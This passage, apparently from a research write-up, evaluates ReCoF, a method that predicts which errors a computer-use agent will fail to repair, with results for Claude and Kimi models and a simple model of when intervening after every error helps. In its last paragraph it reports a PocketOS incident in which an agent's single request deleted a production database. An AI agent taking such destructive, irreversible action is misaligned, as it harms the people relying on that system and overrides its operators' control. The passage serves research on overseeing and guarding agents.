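| Agent's model | Errors left unrepaired | Macro-F1, language model alone | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Unrepaired errors that ReCoF found |
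|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 of 120 | 68.8% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 63 | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18 of 55 | 61.7% | 73.0% | 58.9% |

The gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to mean much, and the larger gain for Kimi K2.5 is based on only 18 unrepaired errors. When ReCoF predicted that an error would remain, it was right about 70% of the time, so roughly three in ten interventions based on it would go to agents that did not need them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, intervening after every error would raise that share to 63%.

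The task would be harder in practice, because Duan and colleagues told ReCoF where each error occurred, whereas a real system would first have to find it. They also did not carry out any interventions, so the results don't show whether help would have worked on the errors ReCoF selected. If an agent cannot repair an error alone, it may not be able to repair it with advice either.

A simple calculation shows why the choice matters more for better agents. Suppose an agent would leave a share $p$ of its errors unrepaired. Guidance rescues a share $g$ of these but spoils a share $h$ of the repairs that the agent would otherwise have made. Helping with every error then changes the overall repair rate by

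$$pg-(1-p)h.$$

In Sentry's paired runs, $p$ was 66.5% and the repair rate rose by 27 percentage points. Those totals do not give $g$ and $h$ separately, but if $h$ was 20%, $g$ must have been about 51%. With those values, guidance after every error would raise the repair rate by only about four points for an agent that leaves 34% of its errors unrepaired, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on desktop tasks. It would do more harm than good for an agent that leaves less than 28% unrepaired.

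How long to wait also depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. When agents recognised and repaired a desktop error, they usually did so within two steps, so waiting that long does little harm if the agent has typed into the wrong field. But at PocketOS, a single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. ReCoF predicts whether an agent will repair an error, but not how much damage it will do first, so a harness would need a separate rule to hold back actions that nobody can undo.
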